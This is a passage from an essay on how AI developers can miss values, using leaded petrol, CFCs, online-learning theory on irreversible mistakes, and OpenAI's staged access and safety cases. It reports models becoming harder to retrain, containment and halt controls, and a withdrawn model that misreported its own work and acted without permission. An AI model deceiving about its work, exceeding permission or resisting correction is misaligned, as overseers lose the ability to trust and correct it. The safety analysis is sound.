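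Correction could also become harder without any deliberate resistance. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025), which despite its similar name concerns models and not their users, predicts that models will become harder to steer as they grow more competent and more aware of their situation. It also predicts that, past some threshold, reversing a settled preference would do more damage to a model's other abilities. The paper proposes to test this by measuring how much retraining it takes to reverse one of a model's refusals and what the model loses in the process. If the prediction is right, developers would face Collingridge's dilemma with each model, because a missing value would be easiest to add early in the model's development, when its developer knows least about what is missing.

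A model's resistance to retraining can be useful, because a model that anyone could easily retrain would also lose its good values easily, as people with copies of open models can show. Correcting an omission depends on whether the people responsible can still change the model or replace it with an earlier one.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, helped to create two products whose histories show how lateness can arise in different ways.

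In 1921, Thomas Midgley found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and some warned against the new fuel from the start. In 1924, several workers died after making the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturers suspended sales the next year, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. Robert Kehoe, a scientist whose laboratory had industry funding, then dominated research on lead for decades. As Genus and Stirling explain, his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge saw this as an example of a wider problem, in which a few experts control a field.

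In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary people carried far more lead than was natural. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The United States began limiting lead in petrol in 1973 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to reduce smog, and this separate problem created part of the early pressure for unleaded petrol. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, 98 years after the first sale.

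The typical level of lead in young American children's blood has fallen by more than 90 per cent since the late 1970s. But the damage to people who breathed lead fumes as children is largely permanent, and some of the lead is still in the soil.

Midgley's other product was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that he and his colleagues developed from 1928 to replace the poisonous or flammable ones in refrigerators. In 1930, he showed an audience that the new gas was neither toxic nor flammable by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. CFCs passed every test that anyone thought to apply, but nobody tested their effect on the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, because nobody had reason to think that a refrigerator could affect it. People knew that lead was dangerous and gave the danger too little weight, whereas the ozone layer was very close to a true omitted value.

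In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs were stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had recorded it too, but software had flagged the readings as suspect because they were so low. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required countries to cut the main CFCs by only about half, but governments later tightened it repeatedly. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and the rest of the world did by 2010.

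A United Nations scientific assessment released in January 2023 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. That recovery cannot undo losses such as the cancers caused by the extra ultraviolet light in the meantime.

People suspected the harm from lead immediately, but serious restrictions took about 50 years. Nobody suspected the harm from CFCs for 46 years, yet a treaty followed 13 years after someone did. This complicates the claim that familiar mechanisms of harm are easier to control. People can argue for a long time about how much exposure to a familiar danger is safe, whereas the hole in the ozone layer left little to argue about. CFCs also had only a few large producers, and consumers weren't attached to them, because a refrigerator with a different gas kept food just as cold.

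The ozone case can encourage supporters of iterative deployment. People discovered a value that nobody had listed while most of the damage was still avoidable, and they improved an inadequate first correction step by step. But the discovery came from two chemists who asked where the gas went, not from users, who had no reason to complain about their refrigerators.

The critics can point out that much depended on luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, considered in his Nobel lecture what would have happened if industry had developed similar compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before scientists were prepared to understand it. The same engineers, applying the same tests, could easily have chosen bromine,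 because none of them knew about this difference. There were 46 years to discover the harm because the compounds they chose contained chlorine instead.

### The price of a lasting loss

The four-attribute model of the recommender system, in which the squares can sum to at most 100 and the best total is 20, gives a rough idea of how much is lost when an omission is found late.

Suppose the omission comes to light after users have left for good, so that community well-being can never rise above 1 again. The designers now correct the system perfectly. The best they can do is to divide what remains equally among the other three attributes:

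3√((100 − 1)/3) + 1 ≈ 18.2.

If well-being is stuck at 0, the best total is 3√(100/3), or about 17.3. These losses of 9 and 13 per cent are permanent, so they add up even though they look modest. If the uncorrected system ran at its worst, with a total of 14.1, for a year and was then repaired completely, the loss would be 5.9 points. A permanent loss of 1.8 points a year exceeds that after a little over three years.

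The loss would also be easy to overlook. After the correction, each of the other three attributes is about 5.7, compared with 5 in the best undamaged state. A reviewer who measured only those three would see a combined score of 17.2 and think it better than the ideal 15. People who joined the platform too late to know the old community might agree.

Adding the attributes assumes that more of one can make up for less of another. This is reasonable for advertising revenue and content diversity, within limits, but some values may be necessary for the others to be worth much. If utility were the product of the four attributes, the best undamaged state would score 625. With one attribute held at 1, the best score would fall 70 per cent, to about 190. With that attribute at 0, the score would be 0 regardless of the other three, which is close to how Yudkowsky pictures a future without boredom.

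## How to learn when some mistakes cannot be undone

The recommender system's designers learned how much well-being mattered by letting it collapse. When a loss may be permanent, a developer needs a way to learn without first making the mistake. Computer scientists have worked out when this is possible, and economists have worked out the value of waiting for information before doing something irreversible.

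### Why trial and error assumes recoverable mistakes

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory about programs that must perform well while still learning. It usually measures failure by regret, the gap between the learner's total payoff and that of a good reference policy (a rule for choosing an action in any situation). An algorithm has a guarantee if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, which allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rare enough. A music service that plays ten million songs can meet this standard even if its listeners hate a thousand of them.

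Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that such guarantees assume that catastrophe cannot happen. They define catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error as well as a global disaster. In the standard theory, a learner's actions have no permanent effect on its surroundings. Reinforcement learning allows lasting effects, but researchers usually assume that the agent can always recover from them or is reset at the start of each episode.

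Without such an assumption, trial and error can fail completely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent with two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and then it can no longer change the outcome.

Some researchers avoid this problem by judging an agent only against what was still possible after its earlier errors. An agent stuck with low reward forever then counts as a success, because all its remaining choices are equally bad. The recommender's designers would do the same if they permanently lost their users and then compared each quarter's results with the best still achievable.

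Plaut, Zhu and Russell use a different measure. The payoff in round t, μₜ, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs:

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

If every round carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, even though the average payoff, 0.999, looks nearly perfect. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the risk in each round would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

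### Asking a mentor

An agent that cannot safely learn from its own mistakes needs another source of information. In the model this is a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor. In each round the agent sees a situation, x, and either acts on its own or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what he would do and the agent does that. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

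The agent has two goals. First, its chance of getting through all T rounds should approach the mentor's as T grows. Regret here is the difference between those two chances, and total regret must shrink to zero, not just the average per round. Second, the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor should also shrink to zero, since having to approve every action would save the mentor little work.

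The agent will probably never meet exactly the same situation twice, so it has to apply old answers to new cases. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that lessons transfer between similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most

L‖x − x′‖,

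where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, no algorithm can meet both goals in every case. Theorem 4.1 shows that if the agent asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others. For example, suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. The agent can ask about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Each wrong choice might not look reckless, because its average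 risk is only 1 in 40,000, but together these choices leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding irreversible harm.

The result is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can then meet both goals under either of two conditions. Both conditions use a standard measure of how freely policies in the class can combine actions across different situations.

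- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means roughly that an opponent who chooses situations one at a time, in response to the agent, cannot keep surprising it forever.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, a less demanding limit, and the situations are "smooth", so no opponent can concentrate them too narrowly on the agent's weak spots.

Their algorithm gives each policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, and it also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering. The weights keep mistakes infrequent, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps the harm from each mistake small.

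Plaut and colleagues conclude that anything an agent can learn without catastrophic risk, it can also learn with such risk if it can ask for help. But the learning may be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on regret after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the bound therefore takes about eight times as many rounds when n = 1, and about two million times as many when n = 10. An actual agent may do better than its worst-case bound, but a developer could not use this bound to certify a coding assistant, whose situations take far more than ten numbers to describe.

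In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to agents that must also earn high reward, in environments with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many possible states. They compare the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so a disaster the agent causes counts against it even if it acts well afterward. The agent's average regret per round still goes to zero, as does the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help. They still assume that lessons transfer between similar situations.

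### When the mentor has the same blind spot

These guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. Suppose he unknowingly takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe in every round. An agent that copies him perfectly has zero regret, but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe. Over enough rounds, both agent and mentor are practically certain to cause one. Plaut and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

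Omitting a value can easily produce such a mentor. Suppose a coding assistant asks a senior programmer whether to write a whole function for a beginner. She checks that the code is correct and approves it, because nobody has asked her to consider what the beginner will be able to do next year. The assistant learns to write whole functions for beginners and stops asking whether it should.

The agent may also fail to ask. It asks when a situation looks unfamiliar, so its measure of similarity has to include whatever makes the situation dangerous. If the assistant sees only the text of each request, a beginner and an expert who ask for the same function look identical, and it will treat the beginner as it learned to treat the expert. Local generalization fails here because the distance between the two cases is zero but the right actions differ.

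Plaut and colleagues cite a result by Kosoy (2019) in which an agent learns to perform as well as possible even though its mentor does not perform that well. The mentor must take only safe actions and sometimes take the best one. The agent can therefore make up for a mentor's lack of skill, but the result does not show how it could avoid a danger the mentor doesn't know about.

Several mentors would help if they had different concerns. A programming teacher might object to the whole function that the senior programmer approved, and the developer could investigate the disagreement even if neither mentor could fully explain it. But all the mentors could still overlook the same value.

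The mathematical model also assumes that the mentor never gets worse at the job. A real mentor might, because the agent asks less as it learns. A programmer who answers one question a month may be badly out of practice when a difficult one arrives. Her firm could have the assistant ask more often than it needs to, or have her do some of the work herself, but either would use up some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

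Another approach is to keep AI systems from becoming too capable for people to judge. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed on 30 November that the industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities, and that the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such a limit could prevent the problem faced by Wentworth's medieval lord, who could not tell which adviser was right about the powder. It would not help a mentor who fully understands the system but has never thought of the value it lacks.

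### The value of keeping a choice open

A developer that may have overlooked something can limit how much it commits before finding out. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible and its costs and benefits were uncertain. If people expect to learn more later, leaving the area alone has extra value, called option value, because they can still develop it afterwards. This value matters even to a planner who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

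Suppose the full release of an AI system earns 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the system has an omission that will cause an irreversible loss of 100. (These figures are invented.) On average, releasing it to everyone at once is worth

10 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 0.

The developer could instead begin with a trial at 5 per cent of full scale, which earns 0.5 in the first period. If the omission exists, the trial does 5 of damage and this reveals the problem. The developer then releases the system in the second period only if the trial was clean. The plan is worth

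0.5 − 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 7.5.

The trial by itself loses 0.5 on average. It is worth running because the developer can stop in the one case in five where full release would be a disaster.

Now suppose the omission does no harm until the system reaches full scale. The trial is clean whether or not the omission exists, the developer goes ahead, and the plan is worth

0.5 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −9.5.

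This is worse than releasing at once, because the developer runs the same risk but gets the benefits of full release for only half as long. The developer would do better to stay at 5 per cent in both periods and earn 1.

Most trials fall between these cases. If a trial has a chance q of revealing an existing omission, the plan is worth −9.5 + 17q, so it breaks even only if q is at least about 56 per cent. If q is 30 per cent, a trial that reveals nothing lowers the chance of an omission only from 20 to 15 per cent. Full release in the second period is worth the risk only if that chance is below 10 per cent.

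How a developer chooses its trial users can greatly affect q. If it gave a coding assistant to one programmer in twenty across the country, each would have colleagues who still worked without it and could repair what it broke, and firms would keep training beginners. If it instead gave the assistant to every programmer in a few towns, firms there could reorganise around it, and the trial might show what happens when nobody nearby can work unaided. Like the year-long trial in one small firm, this would create the conditions of full release at a limited scale. It would also concentrate any harm in those towns, so the people there should be able to refuse, and the developer should keep unaffected programmers ready to help them.

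The calculation also assumes that the developer can end the trial. A trial on five per cent of ChatGPT's users would involve tens of millions of people, and some would protest if OpenAI took away a model they liked, as GPT-4o's users did. If a developer publishes the weights for a trial, it can't end the trial at all, because other people can keep copies of the model.

### Staged access at OpenAI

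OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safety work during research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff contain a model in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the environments for training the most advanced models no longer connect to the live internet, and that a central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. During internal deployment, employees can give a model access to much more, including the internet, company messages and code. OpenAI then relies more heavily on monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour.

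Containment and the 35-second control are useful against omitted values because they limit damage whatever its cause. A sandbox can keep a model away from other people's computers even if nobody has noticed that its values omit any regard for them. However, these controls only work on harm that a model does directly. If a hospital has let its repair staff go and relies on the model instead, stopping the model within 35 seconds will only leave the hospital without repairs sooner.

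Internal deployment can catch omissions that skilled employees run into within weeks. OpenAI found several unexpected failures in its long-running model this way in July. In September, it gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing the model internally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so giving up this release left most of its options open.

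OpenAI already had tests for deception and a name, "scope authorization", for staying within what the user has permitted. People would have noticed an omission without a name or a test only if it bothered them. AI company employees are also unusual users. Few of them are beginners who might never learn to program, and none is a patient in a hospital that depends on the system. Releasing a system externally in steps reaches more kinds of people, but it can reveal a gradual loss only if the steps are far enough apart.

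### Safety cases

In September, OpenAI proposed requiring more evidence earlier, during training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

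*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's proposed process. The documents cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Somebody from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company pauses all affected training.

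This process could catch an omission that affects what a model does during training, such as a disregard for security boundaries. It is much less likely to catch one that harms users, because nobody is using the model yet. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

The dissent report seems the most promising part for catching omitted values, since its writer's job is to think of what the others missed. What it catches depends heavily on who writes it. Another engineer will probably look for another security hole, while someone who has taught programming might ask what will happen to beginners.

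The main objection to a safety case is that it covers only the hazards somebody has listed. Mowshowitz raises this briefly in response to OpenAI's guideline about the completeness of its remaining risks, saying he still worries about "the enumeration pattern". He thinks OpenAI's proposals would greatly improve on current practice if the company fully carried them out, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

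Existing lists of AI risks leave a lot out. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of skill does not clearly belong under any of these headings. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* describes AI companies as surprisingly diligent in mapping risks, but examines how their frameworks differ and how each company chooses which risks to prioritise. Comparing several companies' lists would be an easy way to find some of the gaps in each.

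David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, wrote in a letter published when he left the company that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that if models are becoming as powerful as they seem, the time for trial and error is over. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error cannot cause a catastrophe.

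Robinson's comparison is convincing for dangers that people already know about, such as a model escaping from its sandbox. Extra layers help less with an omitted value, because every layer may have been designed to catch something else. Nuclear engineers and airlines also learned from accidents about many of the dangers they now guard against, so their example does not show that a company can do without trials.

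A developer can partly answer the objection by including an argument that does not depend on a list. The developer could show that, whatever is wrong with the system, only a limited number of people use it, they can manage without it, and it can be withdrawn within a day. The argument gets weaker as more people use the system, so the developer would have to make it again before each expansion.

Part of this argument is easy to test. A hospital could turn its assistant off for a day every few months, with extra staff on hand, and see whether its own technicians could keep the software running. If they couldn't, the hospital would discover that they had lost the skill, even if nobody had suspected it, and could retrain them before a real failure. But switching a system off reveals only what people can no longer do without it. Turning off refrigerators for a day in 1960 would have shown people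 how quickly milk goes sour, but not that refrigerants could damage the ozone layer.
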